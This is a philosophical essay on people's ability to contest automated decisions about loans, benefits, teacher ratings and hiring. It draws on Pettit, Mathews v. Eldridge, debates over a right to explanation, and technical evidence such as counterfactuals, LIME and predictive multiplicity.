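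Governments tax and punish people, so Pettit has to explain how they differ from the master. Locke's answer was consent, but Pettit thinks actual consent is too hard to get and tacit consent too easy. He proposes instead that a public decision is not arbitrary if the people it affects could effectively contest it whenever it went against their interests or opinions, and that this matters more than how the decision came about.

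An effective challenge needs a basis, a voice and a forum. For the loan applicant, the basis would be the lender's reasons, stated so that she can dispute them. Her voice might be a phone line to someone who will take up her complaint. The forum would be a reviewer who listens to both sides and can overturn the refusal. She does not have to win for the challenge to be effective, because if the reviewer judges her case by standards she shares, she can put a loss down to bad luck rather than to the lender's indifference.

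A right to contest has an advantage over consent when the odds are unknown. An applicant has to consent before anyone knows how the model will treat her, but she contests the decision afterwards, when she knows at least that she was refused. Contestation can also help with faults that nobody has imagined. Nobody could have written in a consent form that the model would classify rent as gambling, but a few tenants might reveal the error by contesting their refusals with bank statements.

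One objection is that contestation comes too late. A claimant who wins her appeal eight months after her benefit stopped may have lost her flat by then. This is a good objection to slow appeals, but Pettit requires challenges to be effective, and some will be effective only if the payments continue until the review is finished.

An applicant who can appeal depends on the reviewer, but a lender has much less discretion when a reviewer can overturn its refusals and a court can correct the reviewer than when nobody can correct it. It is reasonable for a borrower to care about the difference. Thomas Simpson has pressed a general version of the objection that contestation only moves power elsewhere. He argues that enough people acting together could override any institution that restrains the powerful, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. This would be decisive if non-domination were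 all or nothing, but a borrower can be less dominated without being entirely free from domination.

Christopher McMahon points out that people reasonably disagree about what their common interests are, so it is often unclear whether a decision respects those interests. The lender set its threshold at a 10% probability of default because it counted only its own losses. It would have chosen 28% if it had given the applicant's losses the same weight. The lender applied its 10% threshold correctly, but the applicant objects to the threshold itself, so an appeal is of little use to her unless the reviewer can consider that too.

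### How much contestation a decision maker owes

Appeals cost money, and Pettit's argument gives no way to decide how much an agency should spend on them. American courts use a test for this from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until 1972, when officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that his disability had ended. They told him why, let him reply in writing and stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him.

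The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It did not write this as a formula, but a natural way to do so is that the government owes a further safeguard if

*L* × *q* × *k* > *C*.

An institution owes a person a safeguard if *q* × *k* × *L* is more than *C*, where *L* is the loss that a wrongful decision causes, *q* is the probability that the existing procedure produces one, *k* is the share of those errors that the safeguard would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose a benefits agency suspends payments automatically. A wrongful suspension costs a claimant £3,000, a hearing beforehand costs the agency £90, and hearings would catch half of the errors. The agency then owes her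 a hearing if 1,500 × *q* is more than 90, which is true if more than 6% of its suspensions are wrongful.

The agency can find *C* in its accounts, and a claimant can estimate *L* fairly well, but *q* and *k* are unknown when the system is new. If analysts can say only that between 1% and 20% of suspensions are wrongful, and that a hearing would catch between 10% and 90% of those, the expected saving is anywhere from £3 to £540. The £90 cost falls within that range, so the inequality can't be used to tell whether the saving exceeds the cost.

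A long record does not necessarily supply the missing values. In Eldridge's case, the parties proposed reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The low figure was an overall rate, and the high one covered only people who kept appealing after officials had reconsidered their cases once. Neither rate is *q*, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, and someone who gave up may also have suffered an error. The Court remarked that bare statistics are rarely a satisfactory measure of a procedure's fairness. It relied partly on its view that medical reports are fairly dependable evidence, but nobody has a comparable reason to trust a new model.

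A court can misjudge even *L*. The majority thought that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, do not depend on financial need, so losing them for a while would usually be less serious. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

An agency can do something about *q* and *k*, however. It could pick 500 suspensions at random, give each claimant a full hearing whether or not they complained, and count the errors. This would cost £45,000. An agency that could afford such a study and chose not to run one should not be able to argue that nobody has shown its error rate to be above 6%, because that would let it benefit from its choice not to check.

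A court that applies the inequality one case at a time also undervalues appeals against automated decisions. If a model misreads every payslip in a certain format, one hearing could expose a fault that affects 300 people, whereas a hearing about a payslip misread by a caseworker corrects one mistake. But the other 299 people benefit only if the agency traces the fault and reopens their cases.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court in 1976 for treating procedure almost entirely as a way to avoid costly mistakes, and for neglecting dignity and equality. A hearing may matter to a claimant even if it changes no outcomes, because it obliges an official to take her account of her own life seriously. This is closer to Pettit's concern. If *q* were zero, the inequality would not require the agency to give anyone a hearing, but claimants would still be at the mercy of an agency that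 happened never to make mistakes.

### When an appeal makes the model worth accepting

The applicant faces a similar trade-off when she chooses between the model and the loan officer. Suppose the lender adds a right of appeal and passes the cost on to borrowers, which makes the model 1 unit worse for her before counting any benefit from an appeal. If the appeal works, a person reads her bank statements, finds the mistake and approves the loan a week late, which is worth 2 units to her. If the reviewer sees only the score that the loan officer saw, the appeal fails in the cases where she needs it.

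| | Model suits people like her | Model is mediocre for them | Model misjudges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision, no appeal | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Automated decision, appeal works | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated decision, appeal fails when the model misjudges her | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| Human decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The working appeal has a worst outcome of 2, compared with −2 for the model alone and 1 for the loan officer, so she chooses it under maximin. It averages about 4.7, compared with 4 and 1, so she also chooses it if she treats the states as equally likely. Its maximum regret is 1, compared with 4 and 9, so she also chooses it under minimax regret. Under the Hurwicz rule, she would do without the appeal only if she put a weight of more than 0.8 on the best outcome.

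The model with a working appeal is also better than the loan officer in every state. Without the appeal, an applicant who put a weight of 0.2 on the best outcome asked for the loan officer, and one who put 0.4 on it chose the model. Both choose the model once the appeal is added, without either becoming more or less cautious.

The failing appeal is 1 unit worse than no appeal in every state, so none of these rules could rank it above having no appeal. A lender could therefore advertise a right of appeal, pay people to run the appeals and still leave its borrowers worse off than if it had offered none.

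She will rarely know which kind of appeal the lender offers. Let *p* be the probability that the model misjudges her and *s* the probability that an appeal would then succeed. The appeal costs her 1 unit in any case, and success is worth 5 more than failure, so it raises her expected utility if

5 × *p* × *s* > 1.

This has the same form as the *Mathews* inequality, and the same two terms are unknown. If she knows nothing about *s*, her worst case is −3, and under maximin she goes back to the loan officer. The lender could reassure her by showing that appeals succeed when the model has made a mistake about someone like her. A high overall success rate would be much weaker evidence, because reviewers might be good at correcting mistyped addresses but useless at spotting income from delivery apps that was misread.

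The table shows when it is rational for her to accept the model, but not that she or anyone else authorised the lender to use it.

### What she needs to know to use an appeal

An appeal is also little use to someone who can't tell whether she has a case. This is one of the main arguments for a moral right to an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases that right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, meaning the ability to represent their interests to those who make the rules, plan their behaviour around the rules, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge, can do none of these things.

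On the account that Vredenburgh takes from Scanlon, an interest supports a right only if the interest is weighty, widely shared and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burdens are tolerable. The interest in informed self-advocacy is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. These include private firms that distribute goods people need for a decent chance in life, so they plausibly include lenders. Lenders would then owe applicants the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and general information about what makes people likely to repay.

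The reasons matter because laypeople often can't use bare evidence. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the test result. People therefore need both explanations and appeals. Knowing why an agency refused a benefit will not reverse the refusal if nobody will hear an appeal, and people can't use an appeals process sensibly if they don't know whether the agency made a mistake.

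Lazar gives a different reason for explanations. He argues that power must meet a *publicity requirement*, which means that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine whether the people who hold power are using it properly and are entitled to it. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. Neither you nor any bystander can establish that the town appointed her, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to give her authority has failed.

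This requirement is mainly meant to benefit the community. Lazar accepts that a full public explanation might help people game a system, and suggests that decision makers could sometimes explain the system in confidence to the public's representatives instead. A lender might therefore satisfy him by opening its model to a regulator, even if its refusal letters gave applicants no reasons. That would give the community some control over the lender, but it would not give applicants a basis for an appeal. For that, they would need something closer to Vredenburgh's right.

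A good explanation may also show that the rule itself is unacceptable. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, argue that a decision maker may subject people to a system only if it follows principles that each of them could reasonably endorse. They assess this by how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it puts an unjustified extra burden on some groups.

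Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, a system for rating teachers in Washington, DC. The city fired teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score could come from a statistical estimate of how much she had raised her pupils' test results. According to the American Statistical Association, most studies find that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in those results. Many pupils were poor, and some were homeless or hungry, which their teachers could not control. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse losing their jobs on this basis, though they might accept the same unreliable scores as private feedback.

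A good appeal also lowers the stakes. But automation can obstruct appeals, as it did in Houston, which used a similar system. The school district refused to correct errors in individual teachers' scores, partly because it would have had to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which would have changed every other teacher's report. When scores depend on comparisons, one person's successful challenge can change the results of thousands of people who never complained.

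Not knowing the odds makes only part of this test harder to apply. The applicant needs some idea of the model's error rate to judge its reliability, and figures for different groups to tell whether it burdens some of them more. She can judge the other two criteria from a plain description. If the model lowers her score because her brother went bankrupt, she can object that she is not responsible for his debts, however accurate the model is. The test is still a form of hypothetical agreement, so passing it would not give a lender her permission.

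### Objections to a right to an explanation

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. Sometimes nobody can tell which facts made the difference to a complex model's decision. Even when somebody can, the explanation may not be the one people need. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she lacks a long credit history. She may still want to know whether the lender values a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth. She is asking for reasons, and Taylor argues that a model has no more reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining on someone.

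The lender does have reasons, though. People at the lender or the vendor chose the training data, decided what counts as a default and set the threshold, and they can explain those choices. Ferreira makes a similar point about design decisions in *Inscrutable processes*, although he otherwise defends relying on systems that nobody understands. Taylor accepts that a model may have reasons by proxy in this way, but notes that companies often keep those reasons secret too. This secrecy is a good argument for making companies disclose their reasons, but it doesn't show that explanation is impossible.

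Disclosure will not always be enough. Someone can explain why the lender chose default as its target without being able to explain how the model got from two years of bank transactions to 14%. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that approximates the complex one, and explaining decisions with its rules. As evidence that general rules can be enough, Vredenburgh cites Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this assumption, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong. But that scheme did follow a simple rule, whereas a simplified account of a lending model may be right about most applicants and wrong about the one who is appealing, whose case is more likely than most to be unusual.

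Taylor argues that the right would require far more scrutiny of institutions than anyone applied to actuaries and bank managers, which puts a heavy burden on its defenders. Vredenburgh replies that employers and public bodies already have to give reasons in many settings without ruinous expense. The article also allows for less detail when the stakes are lower or people have other options. For example, personal explanations from any one scoring model would matter less if a government made banks use several different ones. By the same reasoning, they matter more when ten lenders use the same vendor's model.

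The comparison with bank managers raises the question of whether there is a double standard, which John Zerilli and his co-authors asked in the title of a 2019 article. People often cannot explain their own decisions, and psychologists have found that they invent many of their explanations after the fact. Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what went on in anyone's head. It can state what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used, who had the power to decide and whether they treated similar cases alike. A lender could give the same information about a decision made with a model. If the standard for models is higher, that may be reasonable, because a vendor's mistake can affect many more people than a bank manager's.

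A more practical difficulty is that few people have the time or training to understand a credit model, however well a lender explains it. Vredenburgh therefore argues that institutions should provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. Providing this help makes the right to contest more expensive but much more useful, since a claimant with a caseworker doesn't have to understand the system herself.

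Ferreira doubts that people need to understand. A small child can avoid burns by obeying her parents without knowing that stoves get hot. Adults similarly rely on doctors, and they achieve more by dividing up the work of deliberation than they could alone. But Ferreira assumes that the process succeeds and that it serves goals that the people following it have reason to share. A loan applicant who does not know the model's error rate cannot assume that it succeeds, and the lender's profit is not her goal. Lazar makes a similar point about a drug that works for reasons nobody understands. Patients can reasonably prefer it to a less effective drug that doctors can explain, because trials have measured its effects, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and their doctors also want them to recover.

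According to a short notice from the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, its affiliates Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Much of their position is compatible with a narrower right. A claimant whose income has stopped and who has a month to appeal needs an explanation, but someone whose streaming service recommends a bad film does not.

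Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. On this view, a system that consistently favours the rich is objectionable however it works internally. This works well for patterns that show up in the data, but wrongful refusals rarely show up there. It also does little for an individual, because she can't point out a mistake in her own case unless she knows what the lender believes about her.

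### Judges who do not know what they ought to do

Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that even conscientious judges often shouldn't give the real reasons for their decisions, although defenders of human decisions often assume that people, unlike machines, can give such reasons. Judges can be certain of the facts and still be unsure how they ought to decide, which Cox calls *normative uncertainty*.

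In Cox's example, a driverless car is heading for a crowd. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and steers it into a cyclist, Primo, who survives and sues. On one view of the law, Turner must pay because nobody may use another person's body as a mere means to save others. On another, public necessity is a complete defence. The judge finds the two views equally credible, and each implies that ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious mistake, so it is rational for him to flip a coin. But he should not write that in his opinion. Both views imply that the case is not a toss-up, so a ruling that cited the coin would be wrong on either one. He should rule for Turner, say, and give the reasons that support that ruling.

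The judge's stated reasons therefore differ from the reasons that moved him, even though he has done nothing wrong. Cox argues that the same thing can happen without an exact tie, whenever a judge weighs several theories and then writes an opinion based on one. If so, people cannot justify preferring human judges by saying that their explanations match their actual reasoning.

This weakens one demand for explanations, but an appeal does not mainly require seeing the decision-maker's actual reasoning. Primo can appeal without knowing about the coin. The judge has publicly committed himself to the claim that public necessity is a complete defence, and a higher court can decide whether that is correct. If the claim stands, later courts have reason to follow it, so the stated reasons guide people even though they did not produce the decision. A refusal letter usually lacks this force. If it cites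 a short credit history when the actual cause was irregular pay, the applicant may spend two years building up her history and be refused again. A lender could give its letters some of the force of a judgment by promising the loan to any applicant who refutes the stated reason or later fixes the problem.

Cox also criticises the opposite view, that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Someone has to define "better" before building the machine, and the usual practice is to pick the most plausible definition and apply it to everyone. That is a mistake if another definition might be right and the stakes in a particular case are far higher under that definition.

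For example, suppose the managers who set the lender's threshold are 80% confident that they should count only the lender's losses, and 20% confident that they should give the applicant's losses equal weight. An applicant has a 14% probability of default. On the first view, the expected loss is £688 from refusing her and £1,008 from lending, so refusing is £320 better. On the second view, the expected loss from refusing rises to £2,408, so lending is £1,400 better. Weighted by the managers' confidence, the advantage of refusing is £256 (80% of £320) and the advantage of lending is £280 (20% of £1,400). They should therefore lend, even though they think the view that favours refusing is probably correct.

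This sum depends on measuring both views in pounds. Cox warns that rival theories often share no common scale, and that philosophers have not solved this problem. A programmer could also build the managers' doubts into the model, so the argument does not show that only a human being can take them into account. But the model would need data on how a refusal would harm each applicant, which the lender probably does not have. An appeal lets the applicant supply it. If losing the car would mean losing her job and not just some wages, the case for lending becomes much stronger, and a reviewer who may depart from the threshold can act on that.

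### Challenging a decision and challenging the power to make it

None of this shows that the lender or its vendor was entitled to the power in the first place. The successful investor who takes over an impulsive friend's savings could explain every trade and let the friend appeal to an impartial accountant. The friend would suffer fewer mistakes, but the investor would still have no right to the money. The accountant would decide only whether the investor had managed the savings well, not whether he should be managing them at all.

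Contestability belongs to Lazar's *how* standard, and meeting that standard does not satisfy the *who* standard. In Lazar's view, a wise and kind dictator who allowed appeals against every decree would still lack authorisation, which resembles consent but which a community usually gives collectively, through democratic institutions.

Pettit's partial answer is that citizens must be able to contest laws and policies as well as individual rulings, and that they can vote a government out. If the friend could dismiss the investor at any time, the arrangement would look much more like one he had accepted. But that resemblance depends on the power of dismissal, and very few appeals procedures include anything like it. A claimant who persuades a tribunal that the agency misread her payslips gains no say over whether the agency should use the system at all.

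A right to contest may go further toward justifying a private lender's power than a government's. Lazar distinguishes power that governments exercise in the public's name from ordinary market power, which a community merely permits, and he allows that the procedural standards may not always apply to market power. If a bank already has some claim to choose its borrowers, a good appeals process may be most of what it still owes them. The vendor's position is weaker, because the applicant has no contract with it and usually no way to complain to it. If her appeal succeeds, the lender will correct her file, but the vendor's definition of default will stay the same at the other nine lenders that use it.

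## What a person can prove without seeing the model

Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant a right of appeal, and a reviewer will read whatever she sends. She has the refusal letter, her own papers and perhaps an explanation from the lender's software, but she can't see the model. What could she send that ought to change the decision?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formulate this question mathematically. They point out that research on explaining models has mostly helped people seek recourse. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that the lender judged her correctly and changes her circumstances, for example by paying off a credit card. Someone who contests the refusal thinks the lender misjudged her, so she needs evidence of an error.

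### Three decisions about the same applicant

The lender wants to know whether she will repay, which it can't observe. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default, and let a decision be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The *normatively correct* decision is then

*d*ₙ = *y*.

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay. It doesn't mean that the aim is a good one.

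In practice the lender has to rely on her data, *x*. If *r*(*x*) is the true probability that somebody with those data repays, and *t* is the lowest probability the lender will accept, the *epistemically correct* decision is

*d*ₑ = 1 if *r*(*x*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody knows *r*, however. The lender has its model's estimate, *m*, and a record of her data, *x′*, which may contain mistakes. Its *actual* decision is

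*d*ₐ = 1 if *m*(*x′*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default, so *t*, the minimum probability of repaying, is 0.90. The model estimated her probability at 0.86.

She can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds if *d*ₐ differs from *d*ₑ, meaning her true data warranted a different decision, or on normative grounds if *d*ₐ differs from *d*ₙ, meaning she would have repaid. Often only one of these grounds applies. For example, the lender is epistemically correct to refuse everyone whose true risk of default is 14%, but most of those refusals are normatively incorrect, because most of those people would repay.

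Both tests hold the lender to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people settle most of these disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that remains committed to its standards should correct a decision that breaks them. But both tests exclude some good objections, such as the argument that the lender should count the applicant's losses as well as its own when it sets the threshold.

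She might also be able to prove two weaker claims. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model would decide wrongly about some person, real or imaginary, whose data are close to hers. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate for such a person is wrong, even if the resulting decision is right. Neither claim gives the reviewer enough reason to overturn her refusal, since almost every model is wrong about somebody.

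### Why an explanation may find an error in the wrong place

Three popular methods explain a model's decision by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, so they don't require access to the model's internals. The simplest is the counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. A loan applicant can check whether this explanation conflicts with what she knows about lending.

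Using a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model had refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more doesn't make anyone a better credit risk, so the model has made some kind of error. But the applicant still has to show that the error affected the decision about him.

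Their simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose each applicant has a score *x* between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and a lender approves people above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates 2*x* for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest. Someone with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the lender refuses them. The counterfactual is that a score of 0.26 would have been enough, because it gives an estimate of 0.52. Applicants with scores of 0.20 and 0.26 are almost identical and should get the same decision, so the model is wrong about one of them. It is wrong about the one with 0.26, whom the lender should also refuse. The person who complained has found a real error, but their own refusal was correct.

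**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) has the model score many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores. Each weight indicates whether raising that feature tends to raise or lower the score for data close to the applicant's. For the German applicant, the weight on the amount requested was positive, which conflicts with the sensible rule that larger loans are riskier. This is weaker evidence than the counterfactual because it concerns scores, not decisions. If a model lowers someone's estimated probability of repaying from 0.86 to 0.85 when their income rises, it has the direction wrong, but a lender with a threshold of 0.90 refuses them either way and may be right to. The weights are evidence about the model's scores only if the weighted sum fits the model closely.

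**Anchors** looks for a short list of conditions that nearly always settles the model's decision for cases near the applicant's. In the German data, one such list combined a condition on the current account with a loan of more than 31 months. It covered 83 training records, and the model refused all of them. An experienced loan officer might believe that people with good savings deserve approval even for long loans. Ten of the 83 records showed good savings, so if the officer is right, the model was wrong about those ten. This doesn't help an applicant without good savings. An applicant who has them could prove her refusal wrong from the officer's rule alone, without the anchor, if the rule had no exceptions, but rules like this nearly always do.

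All three arguments also work only if her intuitions about lending are correct. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile work. The German example is also unusually favourable to her. The researchers let that model grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in about 70%. A competent lender would have rejected it, so she should expect conflicts to be less glaring in the models that lenders use.

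### What equally good models would have decided

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The most unusual comes from models the lender did not use.

The vendor made many choices when it built the model, including the type of model, its settings and the random numbers that started the training. It had good reasons for some of these choices but made others by habit or chance. Different choices would have produced other models that perform about equally well. Researchers call a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. They call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set disagree about one person.

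Suppose the vendor trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If her data warrant a refusal, the 30 are wrong. If they warrant an approval, the 70 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from the 100 errs about her with a probability of at least 0.30. In general,

P(*d*ₐ ≠ *d*ₑ) ≥ min{P(*d*ₐ = 1), P(*d*ₐ = 0)},

where the probabilities are over the choices that the vendor might have made. This works even though nobody knows *r* or whether she would repay. It does assume that her data are accurate and that the vendor had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

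The 0.30 bound is not the probability that her own refusal is wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, the lender happened to use one of the 70 models that classified her correctly, but if they warrant an approval, her refusal is wrong. The bound doesn't show which case is more likely, so she can't use 0.30 as *q*, the probability of a wrongful decision, in the *Mathews* inequality. She also can't treat the 100 models as independent evidence, because they all learned from the same records.

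The bound also doesn't detect errors that all the models share. If all 100 classify her rent as gambling and so refuse her, the smaller share is zero, and so is the bound, even though every model is wrong. A lender therefore can't use a low bound to prove that its decision was right, although a high bound can count against the lender.

The figure also does not distinguish small disagreements between models from large ones. Suppose half the models estimate her probability of repaying at 0.899 and half at 0.901. The bound is 0.50, the highest possible, even though the estimates are almost identical. It would also be 0.50 if half the estimates were 0.60 and half were 0.98, which would mean that the vendor knows very little about her. She should therefore ask for the range of scores as well as the split.

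These shares also have some sampling error. With only 100 models, a 30% share of approvals is compatible with a long-run share of about 21% to 39%. The smaller share also tends to come out too low. If the vendor's possible models split evenly, the smaller share in batches of 100 would average about 46% rather than 50%.

The calculation shows her that about three in ten equally good models would have given her the loan, so she knows roughly how much her refusal depended on arbitrary choices. She still doesn't know how likely a wrongful refusal is, and the calculation doesn't cover faults that nobody has imagined.

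### How often the models disagree

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller share the *conflict ratio* and show how to estimate it. Using data on American defendants from the debate over COMPAS, they trained 500 simple decision trees of similar accuracy. For about 48% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. When they used a program that lists every comparably accurate tree of this simple kind, it found more than two million, and the figure rose to 52%. The 52% includes people for whom only one of those two million trees disagreed with the rest, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

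The estimate depends heavily on what the researchers vary. In one test, Frohnapfel and colleagues invented data in which half of the cases had random outcomes. When they trained 10,000 models on exactly the same records, the models mostly agreed, so the estimate missed much of the conflict. Just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the records, gave an estimate much closer to the true figure. A vendor could therefore get a low conflict ratio by training every model on the same data. An applicant could push the ratio up by counting less accurate models as comparable. The test included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one's, and a lender could reasonably reply that a model ten points worse is not equally good.

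The problem may also be milder in practice than in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They built many similarly accurate models from data on about 17,500 releases and found that the models agreed about individuals substantially more than they would in the mathematical worst case. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the models assigns.

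That rule gives the benefit of the doubt to the person whose liberty is at stake. A lender that copied it would have to approve our applicant because of the 30 models, but it would also have to approve someone with a favourable result from only one model in 100. Training more models would lead to more approvals. It would be more reasonable to follow Frohnapfel and colleagues, who want people involved in the decision when the conflict ratio is high.

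Even if every model refuses the applicant, they may not do so for the same reason. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how comparable models can reach the same decision about one person from different features. If the applicant disproves the reason given in her refusal letter, the lender might find another model that refuses her for a different reason.

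### Wrong data and missing facts

Cases of wrong data are much simpler. Suppose the applicant's credit file lists a stranger's debt. She has to prove that the debt isn't hers and that the model would have approved her without it. If removing the debt raises her estimated probability of repaying from 0.86 to 0.93, the lender must approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. If the estimate rises only to 0.88, the file was wrong but the mistake didn't change the decision.

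To make this argument, she needs to see the data that the lender holds about her, because she usually knows only what she typed into the form. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if* access, the ability to have the model score a limited number of alternative inputs. They argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to much of this. The lender must also have kept the right records. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reviewer has to examine the version of the model that made the original decision, along with the inputs it received. If the vendor has since updated the model, a new score may be no evidence about the old refusal.

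This kind of evidence can also expose faults that nobody has thought of. If the lender's record lists £900 a month as gambling, she will recognise the payments as her rent. She doesn't need to know that a payments company changed its transaction codes, or how the model uses them.

Sometimes the data are accurate and the model is good, but it leaves out an important fact. Suppose the applicant's income has been irregular for two years, and she has just signed a contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like this *overruling evidence*. A new fact *z* overrules the decision when the probability of repaying given *x* is on one side of the threshold and the probability given both *x* and *z* is on the other. Her contract might raise the probability from 0.86 to 0.95.

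They support this with the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, and with a proof that an ideal model with more features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, than one with fewer. This is true of the number of errors if the threshold is 50%, but not in general. Suppose a lender loses £7,200 on each default and £800 each time it refuses someone who would have repaid. It minimises its expected losses by refusing applicants whose risk of default is above 10%. If 9 of 100 applicants would default and the lender can't tell them apart, it treats each as a 9% risk and accepts them all. It makes 9 mistakes, which cost it £64,800. A new fact then divides the applicants into two groups of 50, with 1 person who would default in the first and 8 in the second. The lender now refuses the second group, whose risk is 16%. It makes 43 mistakes,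 since it lends to 1 person who defaults and refuses 42 who would have repaid, but its losses fall to £40,800. The extra evidence improves the lender's decisions as measured by its own losses, which don't include what the 42 people lose.

The theorem also concerns a fact the lender knows about every applicant, whereas in an appeal the applicant chooses what to send. She will send her new contract but not the letter warning that her hours may be cut. A reviewer should therefore ask how easily a worse applicant could have produced the same document.

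The lender also has no model that includes *z*, so nobody can calculate the 0.95. The borrower has to persuade a person that the contract matters enough, so the appeal becomes something like a negotiation. Still, overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to proving a decision normatively wrong. A student accused of cheating can sometimes come very close to proof, with early drafts and a version history that show her writing the essay. A borrower can't prove that she will repay, because the repayment hasn't happened yet. If she would repay only because she will win the lottery next year, no evidence available today could show that the refusal was a mistake.

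### Enough to reopen a case, or enough to reverse it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require less of the applicant. They distinguish a *triggering standard*, which she meets by showing a serious possibility of error, from an *overturn standard*, which she meets by showing enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, so they consider a decision contestable if she can get information that would justify a review.

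This makes some of the weaker evidence useful again. The German applicant who would have been approved if he had asked for 38 marks more can't prove that the lender should have approved him, but anyone who heard this would want to look at his file. If I were judging an appeal where 70% of the equally good models gave the lender's decision and 30% gave the opposite one, I would also treat the split as a reason to look again, but not as proof that the lender was wrong.

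 Freiesleben and colleagues list predictive multiplicity among the grounds for reversing a decision, which seems too strong for a split like this one.

Huang and Grote then ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help with each way a decision can go wrong, starting with discrimination. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. Software that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change, so it may report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest.

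A counterfactual can do more here than it could for the German applicant. Kenji has to show only that his race made a difference, not that the employer misjudged his ability. A counterfactual that changes only his race shows this about his own case rather than a neighbour's, and it might be enough to reverse the decision. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his score and had little bearing on the work. And a model that isn't given race can still use a postcode as a substitute for it, and changing the entry for race would not reveal this.

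Discrimination can also depend on a combination of traits. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule this out, somebody has to test every combination of changes. With *n* traits that each have one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two traits and 1,023 for ten.

A generally accurate model may have learned a pattern that doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the prediction would have been different" to identify which pattern to challenge,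 and his diagnosis as the overruling evidence. But he can connect the two only if he knows a fair amount about diet, anaemia and his own condition.

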